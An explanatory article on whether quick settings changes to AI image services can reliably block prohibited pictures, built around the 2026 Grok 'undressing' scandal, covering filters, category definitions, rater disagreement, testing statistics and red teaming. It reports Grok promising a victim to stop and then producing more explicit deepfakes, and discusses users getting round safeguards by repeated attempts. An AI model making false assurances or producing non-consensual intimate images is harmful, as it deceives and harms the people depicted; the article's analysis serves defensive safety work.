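# Can a quick change to an image model's safety settings reliably stop one kind of prohibited picture?

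## How an image service works and what a quick change can alter

A user of an AI image service types a request, or uploads a photograph and asks for a change to it, and a trained network called the image generator produces the picture. The companies that run these services prohibit some kinds of picture, usually including sexualised images of children and intimate images of real people who have not agreed to them. When a service produces such pictures anyway, people often tell the company that a small change to the service's settings or guidelines would stop it.

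Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, became the best-known case in January 2026. On Christmas Eve, Musk had announced a function for editing photos and videos, and many users of X, his social network, then asked Grok to strip real women, and sometimes children, down to bikinis or less. Belanger reported in *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*, an article for Ars Technica, that easy tweaks could make Grok safer. Her expert, Alex Georges, proposed checking both requests and finished pictures, and improving Grok's written guidance. Georges has a commercial interest in the answer because he runs AetherLab, a company that helps AI firms build such safeguards. He also acknowledged that he was making assumptions about how xAI's existing checks worked.

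Riana Pfefferkorn's New York Times op-ed of 12 January, *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, proposes changing the law so that developers can test their generators for illegal output without fear of prosecution. Four days later Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Landers, Cuevas and Craig of PBS NewsHour that she was not sure it was as easy as the headline suggested. She called effective safeguards "really difficult" because users keep finding ways around them. She could not see xAI's internal systems either. Experts who spoke to The Verge described the company's approach as whack-a-mole, and thought it was harder to repair a system afterwards than to design it with safety in mind.

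Georges and Pfefferkorn disagree less than the headlines suggest. Georges was talking about making a poorly guarded service much safer, and Pfefferkorn about keeping out users who are determined to get a forbidden picture. No one doubts that xAI can act fast when it wants to. Pfefferkorn contrasts the untouched editing function with the company's swift intervention the summer before, when Grok started to call itself "MechaHitler". It is still unclear how much a fast intervention achieves. Courts may soon have to consider that question, since Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, xAI's parent company since early 2026, on 23 November over its assurances about Grok's safeguards. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the wording of an injunction would determine what the companies must change and how much freedom their engineers have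 in choosing the fix.

The question is whether an operator can reliably stop one prohibited category of picture by changing settings. A prohibited category is a kind of picture the operator never wants its service to produce, and a settings change is one that takes hours or days and does not involve retraining the image generator.

### From request to picture

Suppose a user of a chat service asks for a picture of a woman reading on a beach. The request goes first to a language model, which processes it together with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The model responds with a refusal, a written answer, or an order to the image generator. When it orders a picture, it often rewrites the request and may add details such as the time of day, the camera angle, or what the woman is wearing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that can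 search the web and develop a basic prompt before the picture is generated. The text that reaches the generator can therefore contain details that nobody typed, and a check on only the user's sentence will miss them.

A request filter examines the text, and any uploaded photo, before the generator starts. The filter is typically a classifier, a separate network that scores each input for each prohibited category. If a score passes the threshold the operator has chosen, the service doesn't run the generator. Services differ in how many checks they run and where they put them. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a policy check ahead of the image model, a check on text and image inputs, and a check on the finished picture.

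If the request gets through, a text encoder converts it into long lists of numbers that guide the generator. Phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, which is one reason a list of forbidden words covers only some of the requests that lead to a given picture.

Most generators of the past few years are diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise. To train one, engineers take a very large collection of captioned pictures and mix random noise into each, anywhere from a light speckle to complete static. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the encoded caption, and estimates the noise the engineers added. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the estimates are close to the actual noise.

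Generation runs the process backwards. The service starts from pure static, and the network estimates which part of it is noise, given that the picture should show a woman reading on a beach. The service subtracts some of that estimate and repeats the step, often a few dozen times, though some faster models need a handful. The steps settle the layout first and then the detail. Many systems work on a compressed version of the picture and expand it to full size at the end.

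The model starts each picture from random static, so the same request yields a different picture each time, and one acceptable result is weak evidence that the next hundred will be acceptable. An engineer who wants to block a category of picture can't delete it from a list of subjects, because the network contains no such list. The same weights that let it draw bare skin also let it draw faces, swimming pools and medical diagrams.

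The generator also fills in whatever the request leaves open, using patterns in its training pictures. The request for a woman on a beach does not mention clothes, so the generator supplies what she wears, if anything. Georges told Belanger that if the training pictures link an ordinary setting with revealing dress, an innocent request can produce a picture that breaks the rules. According to The Verge, Grok's "spicy" video mode produced nude deepfakes of Taylor Swift in August 2025 without a request for nudity. This is an extreme example because the mode's name suggests sexual content, but it shows that the forbidden element need not appear in the user's text.

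Some newer generators build a picture mainly by predicting one token after another, roughly as a language model builds a sentence, rather than by denoising. Each token stands for a small piece of the image. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* calls GPT-4o "autoregressive", the technical term for this piece-by-piece prediction. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), image generation is built deep into that same model, in contrast to the company's earlier DALL·E 3 series. An operator can still write instructions for such a model and place filters before and after it. But because one network handles both the conversation and the picture, retraining it to remove a kind of image risks side effects on everything else it does. Engineers would also need some equivalent of the steering methods they designed for denoising.

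An output filter then examines the finished picture, including details the request left open, which the request filter could not check. But by then the service has already used the computing time to generate the picture, and the filter has to recognise the prohibited category from pixels.

The last step is delivery, which differs between products. In a private chat, only the user sees the picture, but on X, Grok can post it as a public reply. The operator can still withhold the picture from some viewers, such as those in a certain country or those who have not passed an age check.

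### Editing a photograph

The Grok affair was mostly about editing, which puts different demands on the safeguards. A diffusion model can edit in several ways. The service can add some noise to the uploaded photo and then denoise it, which preserves the composition. It can regenerate one region and leave the rest of the photo unchanged. Or it can feed an encoding of the photo into the network at every step, along with the encoded text. A token-based generator takes the photo as additional input tokens and generates the new image's tokens after them.

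Whichever method the service uses, the uploaded photo supplies the person's likeness. A generator that works from text alone can draw a film star because its training data probably included thousands of captioned photos of her. It cannot draw a particular schoolteacher, because its training data didn't pair her face with her name. A service that accepts uploads can draw her once somebody provides her photo. Blocking famous names or removing famous faces from the training data therefore helps prevent abusive pictures of celebrities made from text, but does almost nothing to prevent those made from uploaded photos.

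Editing also makes the request harder to judge. An instruction to change someone's outfit is routine when a clothes shop applies it to its own catalogue, but abusive when a stranger applies it to a holiday snapshot. A filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two. Checking the photo as well helps, but a photo doesn't show whether the person consented, and a classifier can at best estimate whether the person is real and how revealing the result would be. Editing tools also keep improving. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.5 retains more of the original's details when it edits, which honest users want but which also makes fakes more convincing.

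On X, users could ask Grok to alter photos that other people had posted. Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, reported for CNN that the surge began when users found they could tag Grok under a post and ask it to alter the picture. Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues that people with no X account were also exposed, because somebody else could post a photo of them or their child.

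Editing is separate from generation, however, and an operator can switch it off and leave the rest of the service running. People debating how well filters work can easily overlook this option.

### Where the operator can act

The operator can change something within days at nearly every stage of this path, and at several stages can also change a trained network, which takes longer.

| Place on the path | Settings change (hours or days) | Change to a trained network (usually weeks or more) |
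|---|---|---|
| Entry | Switch off a function such as photo editing; limit it to paying or age-checked accounts, or to certain countries | None |
| Language model | Rewrite the system prompt | Retrain the model to refuse other requests |
| Request filter | Turn on an existing filter; move its threshold | Train a new classifier |
| Image generator | Add a negative prompt; adjust a steering parameter | Retrain on different pictures; erase a concept |
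| Output filter | Turn on an existing filter; move its threshold | Train a new classifier |
| Delivery | Withhold pictures by country or by age check | None |

A negative prompt is text describing what the generator should avoid while making the picture. Concept erasure changes a trained generator so that it no longer produces a chosen concept.

The changes in the right-hand column are slow, and not only because of computing time. Engineers have to assemble the data, run the training, and then check that the new network still does everything the old one did, because the same weights produce both permitted and prohibited pictures. Some methods of concept erasure need little computation, but an operator who skips the check afterwards puts the whole product at risk.

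New classifiers are a borderline case. Training one may take weeks, though an operator that obtains a ready-made classifier might connect it in days. Adding one still counts as a settings change because the image generator itself does not change. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists separate cards for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and for the image model ChatGPT Images 2.6. The company also writes that its safeguards for Images 2.5 rest on the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, which built on those for version 1.5. Much of the safeguard system carried over as the generators changed, with additions for new risks.

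Restricting who may use a function differs from other changes because it leaves the function itself unchanged. In early January, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. Popular AI notes that a paywall changes who can request an edit, but the tool still has to separate permitted edits from prohibited ones. Payment may deter some people, and it ties requests to an identifiable account, but it does not make an abusive request from a subscriber less likely to succeed.

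Other quick changes followed within days, and they show how hard it is to tell from outside which part of the path an operator has altered. *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (Gold, 2026) reports observations by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content. Grok had begun to refuse more image requests, even from subscribers. Sometimes it described a scene in words instead of making a picture, and sometimes it made a blander picture than the user had asked for. The written descriptions suggest a change at the language model. The blander pictures could come from rewritten requests, steering of the generator, or both. Copyleaks concluded only that X seemed to be trying several mechanisms at once, with inconsistent results.

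Some policies also can be carried out only through settings. In a 14 January post reproduced by Popular AI, Musk wrote that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults, but never of real people, when a user has enabled adult content, and that the rule would vary with regional law. A generator that could not draw nudity, or that drew it for everybody, would break that policy. The operator has to keep the model's ability to draw nudity and decide for each request whether to allow it. Retraining alone cannot do that, because the network has no information about a user's country or account settings unless the surrounding service supplies it.

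### One generator, several access routes

Users can reach the same image generator through several access routes. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit dated 24 March against X, xAI and SpaceX, lists the routes to Grok. On X, users could open a dedicated Grok tab, tag the @Grok account in a post, or press an "edit image" button. Outside X, they could use a standalone app or website, which also turned pictures into short videos. The city alleges that the app could produce more explicit material than the chatbot on X.

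Each route can have its own system prompt, filters and thresholds, so a settings change on one may not reach the others. A retrained generator, by contrast, takes its new behaviour to every product that runs on it. The January measures illustrate the problem with settings changes. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found that about half of the @Grok images in its sample from late December showed people in minimal attire, and that by 13–14 January the share had fallen below 10 percent. Grok's own website and app still gave far more explicit pictures. Some of the drop on X may have come from the paywall, which changed who was requesting images.

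Euronews (2026) reported the same gap a week after X announced "technological measures" against edits that put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics had looked at 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Grok as a whole was therefore still producing sexual images despite the new rules on X. The figure does not measure how many requests the safeguards failed to stop, because Grok permits some adult content and the count includes pictures of people who do not exist.

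The same division limited Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator. It opened an investigation of X in January but had no power to examine how people made illegal pictures with the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act only partly covers chatbots. xAI, which later took the name SpaceXAI, restricted that service separately after talks with the regulator. The first measures concerned images of real people in revealing clothing. Later ones stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic pictures through the service.

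A developer interface adds more routes to the generator, because other companies use it to build their own products. Each company writes its own instructions and decides which filters to add to those the provider enforces. If the model's developer has published its weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and later changes to the original service don't affect that copy.

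## Where the prohibited category begins and ends

Each of these settings enforces a rule about which pictures to block, and somebody has to write that rule first. People mean different things by "no nudity". Some want no bare bodies at all. Others don't mind a nude in an art lesson but object strongly to a picture of a clothed neighbour in a sexual pose. Many of the Grok pictures behind the outcry of January 2026 showed people in bikinis, so even a filter that caught every nude would have let them through.

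### Four categories

Nudity is the simplest category, because it concerns only the body in the picture. A detector can find exposed skin and, with enough labelled examples, particular body parts. The operator still has to choose which parts to prohibit. The Government of Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) defines "sexual organs" as the genital organs, the anal region, and breasts that are or appear to be female. A detector built on that list has to find bare chests and classify them by sex.

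Sexualised but clothed pictures show none of the listed parts but present a person sexually through pose, framing, dress or setting. Everything relevant is visible, but viewers interpret it differently. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked people to judge pictures that an image generator had made from short texts. For the text "A secretary sitting on the table", 19 raters marked the picture as sexual, 18 as a stereotype, and four as not harmful. Raters could give more than one reason, so the first two groups probably overlap.

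Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means real or synthetic intimate pictures of a real person that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. An operator can tell from a finished picture that it is intimate, but can't tell from it, or from an uploaded photo, whether the person is real or consented. The operator could collect consent separately, for instance by having people verify their own faces, but that would be a new function rather than a changed setting.

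Whether an image is CSAM depends on the age of the person shown. A picture doesn't contain a real person's date of birth, and an invented person has none, so a rule about invented people can only refer to the age that viewers would guess. Older teenagers and young adults look alike, so some cases will be doubtful however well a classifier estimates age. The legal definition may also depend on purpose. One part of Canada's amended definition covers material whose "dominant characteristic" is the depiction, "for a sexual purpose", of a sexual organ of someone under eighteen. That condition allows for medical textbooks, but someone has to decide what the purpose was.

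FIRE, an American free-speech group, points out that the First Amendment generally protects nudity and sexual content involving adults. In the United States, a ban on adult nudity is therefore mostly a company's own choice, and the company can draw the line wherever its software works best. It cannot do this for CSAM or the kinds of NCII that the law prohibits, because legislators defined those categories without regard to what a classifier can recognise.

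### Rules that companies and legislators have written

An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and the sexualisation of children. It had a general privacy clause but no specific rule against putting an adult stranger in a bikini, which few people would call pornographic. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), the same company's policy since 14 August, keeps the old prohibitions and adds one on "undressing or nudifying real persons". It also forbids altering a real person's likeness to show them in an "intimate or sexual context".

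The new wording covers the bikini edit much more clearly, but "context" is harder to detect than bare skin. The clause has no exception for people who agree to the edit, although its heading is about violating privacy, which could imply one. If the company applies the clause to everybody, it no longer has to ask about consent, but it still has to decide whether the person pictured is real and which contexts are intimate.

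Grok's rule for invented people is looser. The Hans India's *X Curbs Grok’s Bikini Edits on Real People* quotes in full Musk's allowance for imaginary adults. It covers only "upper body nudity" and uses the standard of R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict for under-17s. Of his three conditions, only "upper body" can be checked by looking at the picture. Whether someone is imaginary depends on facts outside the picture, and an invented person's age can only be guessed. The film standard doesn't settle much either, because film raters judge a scene within a whole film, and a single generated picture has no story around it.

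X's rule for real people, from the same day, is ambiguous. The German broadcaster DW quotes its wording, "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", which could mean editing photos of people already wearing bikinis or editing people into bikinis. Most reports took it the second way, which fits the complaints. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* describes a further rule against generating real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire", which X applied only where such pictures are illegal. To follow that rule, X has to decide both what the picture shows and what each country's law forbids.

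OpenAI has taken a stricter approach. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Google and OpenAI keep their systems away from explicit material, while xAI's terms warn that output may include "sexual situations". For Images 2.5, OpenAI lists sexual content among the policy categories it tests and runs several sets of evaluations for the higher-risk categories around minors. It has also shifted its evaluations towards the risk of real harmful output and away from matching pictures to a taxonomy.

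The *Sora 2* system card describes a rule that avoids the question of consent. When OpenAI launched the video generator, it restricted uploads of images that feature a photorealistic person. A classifier can check for this from the image alone, so the operator needn't establish who the person is or what they agreed to. The rule also restricted users who wanted to animate their own portraits. Pfefferkorn had described the alternative a few days earlier in a Business Insider (2025) article about xAI, saying that a developer that doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" faces a more complex problem with more grey areas.

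Canadian legislators also had difficulty defining the prohibited category. Justice Canada's *Protecting Victims Act* (2026) explains that the old offence of distributing intimate images without consent did not apply to sexual deepfakes. The first draft of the new law covered pictures that show a person nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity. According to Tech Newsday's *House committee expands deepfake bill to include “nearly nude” images* (2026), critics objected that this definition would not cover many of the pictures Grok users had made of real people.

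A parliamentary committee therefore added "nearly nude" deepfakes to the bill. Narcity's *MPs amend bill to include 'nearly nude' deepfakes* reports that Patricia Lattanzio, parliamentary secretary to the justice minister, thought the change clarified the offence and matched evolving case law. Rhéal Fortin of the Bloc Québécois objected that the term wasn't specific enough. MPs voted down a further proposal to cover sexualised or humiliating contexts, so the amendment widened the offence based on how little the person is wearing rather than the context of the image.

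The version that became law has separate tests for recordings and synthetic pictures. A recording counts as intimate only if the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. A synthetic picture counts if it shows an identifiable person nude, nearly nude, exposing sexual organs or engaged in explicit sexual activity, and viewers would probably mistake it for a recording. A nude cartoon of a politician falls outside that definition, though it would probably break SpaceXSI's rule on likenesses. British Columbia's civil statute, as quoted by the legal blog privacylawyer.ca, also says "nude or nearly nude", but it applies whether or not the person is identifiable.

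### Five hard cases

None of the five pictures below is graphic, but the rules treat them very differently. The table follows the usual reading of X's January rule, that it bans editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

| Picture | A plain ban on nudity | X's rule on edits of real people | Canada's definition of a synthetic intimate image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nude in the style of a classical painting | Blocks it | No effect | Outside: nobody would mistake it for a recording |
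| A medical diagram of the reproductive organs | Blocks it | No effect | Outside: it shows no identifiable person |
| A photorealistic picture of an invented woman breastfeeding | Blocks it if a partly covered breast counts | No effect | Outside: she is not an identifiable person |
| A swimwear advertisement, edited from a photo of a model who agreed | Allows it | Blocks it | May fit, but her consent rules out the offence |
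| The same swimwear added to a stranger's photo | Allows it | Blocks it | Fits if the result looks real and "nearly nude" covers the garment |

The plain ban can block three pictures that few people would want to prohibit, and it allows the one that caused the scandal. An operator could add exceptions for art, medicine and breastfeeding, but each exception requires another judgement about what a picture is for. Musk's allowance for imaginary adults doesn't help much, because many classical nudes and the medical diagram show more than the upper body, and the breastfeeding picture becomes available only to users who have switched on adult content.

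The two swimwear pictures are the harder problem, because they could be identical. X's rule treats them alike, so a shop can't use Grok to show its swimwear on a willing model. Canadian law separates them by consent. A court can establish consent because it looks at one picture after the event and can hear from the person in it. An image service has to decide within seconds, and the person in the picture usually doesn't know about the request.

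### From a rule to a label

A filter has to learn a rule of this kind from examples. Engineers collect pictures, and people called raters label each one according to written guidelines. The engineers combine the ratings into one answer per picture and train a classifier to reproduce those answers. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) note in *Whose View of Safety?* that safety evaluations often have only three to five ratings per item, which the evaluators average into a single verdict of safe or unsafe. If two out of five raters thought a picture was sexual, the final label may not reflect their view at all.

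Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, criticise the yes-or-no labels produced by widely used classifiers such as NudeNet, which looks for nudity, and Q16, which judges more broadly whether a picture is inappropriate. They argue that sexual content combines several criteria, such as a naked body, a sexual act and a suggestive pose, and that an engineer can't work out from a single score which criteria a picture met, where in the picture, or how badly. An operator that wants to allow the painted nude and block the suggestive pose needs that information.

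A single score can also mislead, because the usual classifiers often count meaningless noise as safe, as Kil and colleagues found. In one of their tests, they gave a concept-erasure method 79 prompts meant to produce nudity. None of the pictures clearly broke the rule, but 46 percent no longer showed a recognisable subject. A yes-or-no nudity check would record that result as a complete success.

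The researchers propose four labels: safe, partial violation, full violation, and not relevant, which is for pictures that no longer show the requested subject. They used a model that reads both images and text to assign the labels, then compared its labels with those chosen by 20 people. Its labels matched theirs on 93 percent of 43 sexual-content pictures, but on only 70 percent of 40 harassment pictures. The samples are small, but the gap is plausible because harassment depends more on circumstances than nudity does.

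Even with four labels, someone has to decide where the prohibited category begins. For their main safety score, Kil and colleagues count "partial" together with "safe", which a stricter operator would probably not accept. The labels also cover only what is visible, so they would not separate the willing model from the stranger.

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, do use information from outside the picture. They judge each model output twice, once on its own and once together with a summary of what the user was trying to do. An output passes only if it is judged safe both times. A medical rescue scene with heavy bleeding can fail the first test even though the request was innocent. The stranger in swimwear would pass the first test but could fail the second.

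This is a better match for the Grok cases, and the automated judge agreed with human evaluators 94 percent of the time. But all 2,939 test inputs were malicious by design, and the part of the system that summarises the user's intent also receives the category of harm. A live service gets a mix of requests from shops, parents and harassers, and it has to infer intent from a sentence and a photo without being told the category of harm. The researchers also did not study false alarms on harmless but sensitive requests, and those errors would matter most to the shops.

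### How often people disagree

If people disagree about where a category ends, a classifier trained on their answers can't resolve their disagreement. Rastogi and colleagues measured this disagreement for generated pictures. They recruited 637 raters, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and collected about 32 harmfulness ratings for each of 1,000 pictures. Agreement between the raters was 0.24, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

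That level of agreement is low, but an operator would see less disagreement in ordinary traffic, because the researchers deliberately chose pictures that trained reviewers had already disagreed about. They also asked how harmful each picture was on a five-point scale, and people may agree that a breast is visible but disagree about whether the picture harms anyone.

The same data include verdicts on 300 pictures in the sexually explicit group from two ready-made classifiers and from reviewers trained in safety policy, a comparison closer to an operator's daily work. All three called 115 of the pictures safe and 51 unsafe, but they did not all agree on the other 134, or 45 percent. These 300 pictures also came from the contested end of the range.

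Hiring different raters would change some verdicts, but raters would still disagree. When raters scored harm to themselves, the probability that a woman's score was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. That gap is real but small, so most of the variation is within each group.

With trained people and a narrow question, agreement can be much higher. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) used two annotators with advanced degrees in computing and experience of judging unsafe images. On one labelling task, they gave the same answer for 89.6 percent of the pictures. Their agreement on three tasks ranged from 0.72 to 0.79 on a statistic that also corrects for chance. Rastogi and colleagues used a different statistic, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Two specialists with similar training may also miss the same things.

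*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three reasons annotators disagree. They may misapply the task, the policy may leave a case open, or they may hold different values, for example about sexual content. The study's examples are chatbot answers labelled by language models, so they don't show how common each cause is among people judging pictures. The distinction can still help an operator choose a response. Better training reduces misapplication, and rewriting the rule reduces disagreement over cases it left open. Differences in values remain even when everyone understands the rule, so the operator has to decide whose view to apply.

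Wang and colleagues analysed 5,372 comments from the same raters and found that they also reacted to distorted faces, poor image quality, and mismatches between the text and the picture. When the text described a sleeping man with red paint over him, 28 raters marked the picture as violent. Several explained that the paint looked like blood unless one had read the description, which is not available to an output filter that receives only the picture.

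### Which rules a setting can state exactly

An operator can state a rule exactly if it refers to the service's own functions or to visible features on a fixed list. "No editing of uploaded photos" is exact, and the service can enforce it without examining any pictures. "No picture in which any of these body parts is uncovered, whatever the style or purpose" is also exact, although a detector will make mistakes in applying it. "No uploads that show a photorealistic person" is nearly exact, but some realistic drawings and retouched photos will be doubtful cases.

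Rules that list garments can still require judgment. "Bikinis" and "underwear" in X's rule are fairly definite, but whoever applies the rule must decide what counts as "similar attire", as with "nearly nude" in Canada. An operator could replace such words with a measured share of exposed skin. This would be precise, but it would treat a swimmer at a competition and a woman in a sexual pose alike if they showed the same amount of skin.

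No setting can determine from the picture alone whether the person shown is real or has consented, however good the software is. The operator can instead choose a broader rule that doesn't depend on those facts. It doesn't need to know who consented if it blocks intimate edits of everybody, or who is real if it blocks intimate edits of everyone who looks real. Each step makes the rule easier to apply but also blocks more pictures that nobody had a reason to prohibit.

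Age is a harder problem. A service that blocks all nudity doesn't have to decide whether an invented nude figure is seventeen or nineteen, while a service with Musk's allowance has to decide every time. But both services still prohibit sexualised pictures of clothed minors, so both must estimate age. OpenAI announced "stringent" moderation thresholds for content involving minors in Sora 2. An operator can set such a threshold so that doubtful cases count as children, but the service will then refuse some pictures of young-looking adults that it would allow of other adults.

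## What it takes to call a fix reliable

Once an operator has written its rule, it has to decide how often the service may break that rule. People who argue about whether a quick change "works" often have different limits in mind, and a change that meets one limit can fall far short of another.

### Three standards

Under the loosest standard, a fix is reliable if the service produces fewer prohibited pictures than before. X's January 2026 restrictions met this standard, judging by the steep fall AI Forensics measured in @Grok's pictures of people in minimal attire. A fall on that scale spares many people, but a service can meet this standard and still produce many prohibited pictures. The count can also fall for reasons unrelated to the fix, such as users losing interest or switching to another way of accessing the model.

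A stricter standard limits the miss rate. For example, an operator might promise that at most one in a thousand prohibited requests will produce a prohibited picture. This promise doesn't depend on how many people make such requests, and an outsider with enough access can check it. But it means little without a false-alarm rate, because a service that refuses every request has a miss rate of zero.

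The strictest standard is that the service never produces a prohibited picture. Most people probably want this for CSAM. An operator can meet it for a single function by switching that function off everywhere. If the function stays on, a single prohibited picture means the fix has fallen short, and no amount of testing can rule one out.

### Accidents and repeated attempts

The miss rate also depends on who is asking. Some users get a prohibited picture by accident, like someone who asks for a woman reading on a beach and gets a picture of a topless woman. These users rarely want the picture and have no reason to try for another. Because their requests are permitted, a test made up only of prohibited requests will not measure how often this happens. The operator also has to run ordinary requests and count the prohibited pictures that result.

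Other users, the ones Pfefferkorn was worried about, want the picture and try again when the service refuses. For these users, the operator needs to know the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, because one success is enough to harm the person in the photo.

An example with invented figures shows how far apart the standards are. If a service receives a million prohibited requests a day and misses 0.1 percent of them, it produces 1,000 prohibited pictures a day, or 365,000 a year. This assumes one picture per request and a miss rate measured on the same mix of requests that users send. If the test requests were easier to recognise than the real ones, the true number is higher. If the service handles a billion requests of all kinds each day, the same 1,000 pictures are 0.0001 percent of its output, so an operator and a critic can quote very different percentages for the same failures.

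Suppose a persistent user has a 2 percent chance of getting a prohibited picture on each attempt. Each attempt then has a 0.98 chance of failing, and the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 0.36. The user therefore has about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one prohibited picture. The table repeats the calculation for other invented rates.

| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 50 attempts | After 200 attempts |
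|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

To keep a user who tries 50 times below a 1 percent chance of success, the operator needs a success rate of about 0.02 percent per attempt, one hundredth of the rate in the top row.

These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. In real services, the chance of success over many attempts can be lower or higher than these figures. The generator's results vary between attempts, but a request filter normally gives the same text the same score, so a user gains nothing by resending a blocked request. In the extreme case, an average of 2 percent could mean that 2 percent of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Sending one request chosen at random 50 times would then still have only a 2 percent chance of success. A user who learns from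 each refusal will succeed more often than the table shows.

The operator can also limit the number of attempts. If it suspends an account after five blocked requests, the chance in the first example falls from 64 percent to about 10 percent, provided the suspension keeps the user out. This is a useful settings change too, but it doesn't lower the miss rate per request.

### What a clean test can prove

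Suppose engineers make a fix, send the service 300 prohibited requests, and get no prohibited pictures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate comes from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* when *n* independent tests produce no failures.

If the true miss rate were 1 percent, each test request would have a 99 percent chance of being stopped, and the chance of stopping all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. A higher miss rate would make that even less likely, so the engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is no higher than 1 percent. They can't say much about lower rates. At the invented volume of a million prohibited requests a day, their result is compatible with anything from no prohibited pictures to 10,000 a day.

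Testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a failure rate ceiling of 0.1 percent, and about three million to support a ceiling of one in a million. No number of tests can show that the failure rate is zero.

A small test is much better at exposing a bad fix than at confirming a good one. If a fix misses 20 percent of prohibited requests, 30 such requests will almost certainly produce at least one prohibited picture. A journalist can therefore show in an afternoon that a fix is failing, while the operator may need thousands of tests to show that it is working.

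The rule of three assumes that the test requests are a random sample of those the service will receive, which is hard to arrange. Three hundred rewordings of one idea are closer to a single test than to 300. The requests that persistent users will send next month cannot be sampled, because those users have not thought of them yet. The rule also assumes that whoever checks the results recognises every prohibited picture, but raters often disagree about where a category begins.

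### Why a test result goes out of date

Even a large, well-chosen test shows only how the service performs on the day of the test. The operator may soon replace the generator, and a filter that worked on the old generator's pictures may do worse on the new one's. The operator may also add a function. Engineers who tested Grok in mid-December 2025 would have learned little about the photo-editing function that Musk announced on Christmas Eve. Users also copy each other, as they did when tagging Grok under strangers' photos, so the mix of requests can change within days.

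An assurance from the chatbot itself is even weaker evidence. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued in January 2026 over sexualised deepfakes of her. In a CBS interview that Landers and colleagues replayed, she said Grok had acknowledged that she did not consent and had promised to stop, but then produced more images that were more explicit. If her account is right, the promise was only generated text, and generated text does not in itself change a threshold or switch off a function.

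Calling a fix reliable takes continued testing. One way to test is red teaming, which means attacking one's own system as a malicious user would. The Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child abuse, lists "iterative" among the marks of effective red teaming in its guidance *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*. It also recommends that testers follow changing tactics and work in several languages.

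Engineers could reasonably check for a rising miss rate by testing 300 new requests each month. If the rate rose from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, a monthly test would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one miss. About a quarter of the tests would also find one if the rate stayed at 0.1 percent, so engineers would need a larger test before concluding that it had risen. The requests have to be new each time because engineers may have adjusted the filters until they blocked the old ones.

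### The legal obstacle to testing

Such testing takes time and money for most categories, and for CSAM it may also be a crime. The only way to find out whether a generator will produce CSAM is to try to make it produce some, and a successful test creates an illegal picture. Engineers can test a request filter on text alone, with the generator disconnected, but they won't learn what the generator would draw when the filter misses something.

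Pfefferkorn told Landers and colleagues in January 2026 that American law had no exception or defence for research or testing involving illegal imagery. She said malicious users try everything, while the people trying to stop them are limited in what they can do. In an op-ed quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, she argued that the law fails to distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users, which "frightens companies" away from rigorous testing.

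She proposes a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects people from prosecution if they meet its conditions. According to a summary by Newser, she wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a national law for responsible testing of AI models for CSAM. Her precedent comes from computer security, where the Justice Department in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries, protected researchers who look for security flaws in good faith. The conditions would be difficult to set, because a law that protected anyone who claimed to be testing would also protect offenders who made that claim. The law would have to specify who may test, under what supervision, and what happens to the pictures afterwards.

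A safe harbour would help most with services run by companies that want to comply. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, which describes the Stanford research behind the proposal, notes that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included pictures of real abuse. People who run such models privately will not submit them for testing. But mainstream services have tens of millions of users and may produce CSAM inadvertently, and their operators would find that kind of failure by testing.

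The legal obstacle also explains only part of what went wrong with Grok. An engineer can test whether the service will put an adult into a bikini by using a photo of a consenting colleague, and the result is not CSAM. Pfefferkorn herself wrote that xAI could be doing more to make its models safer.

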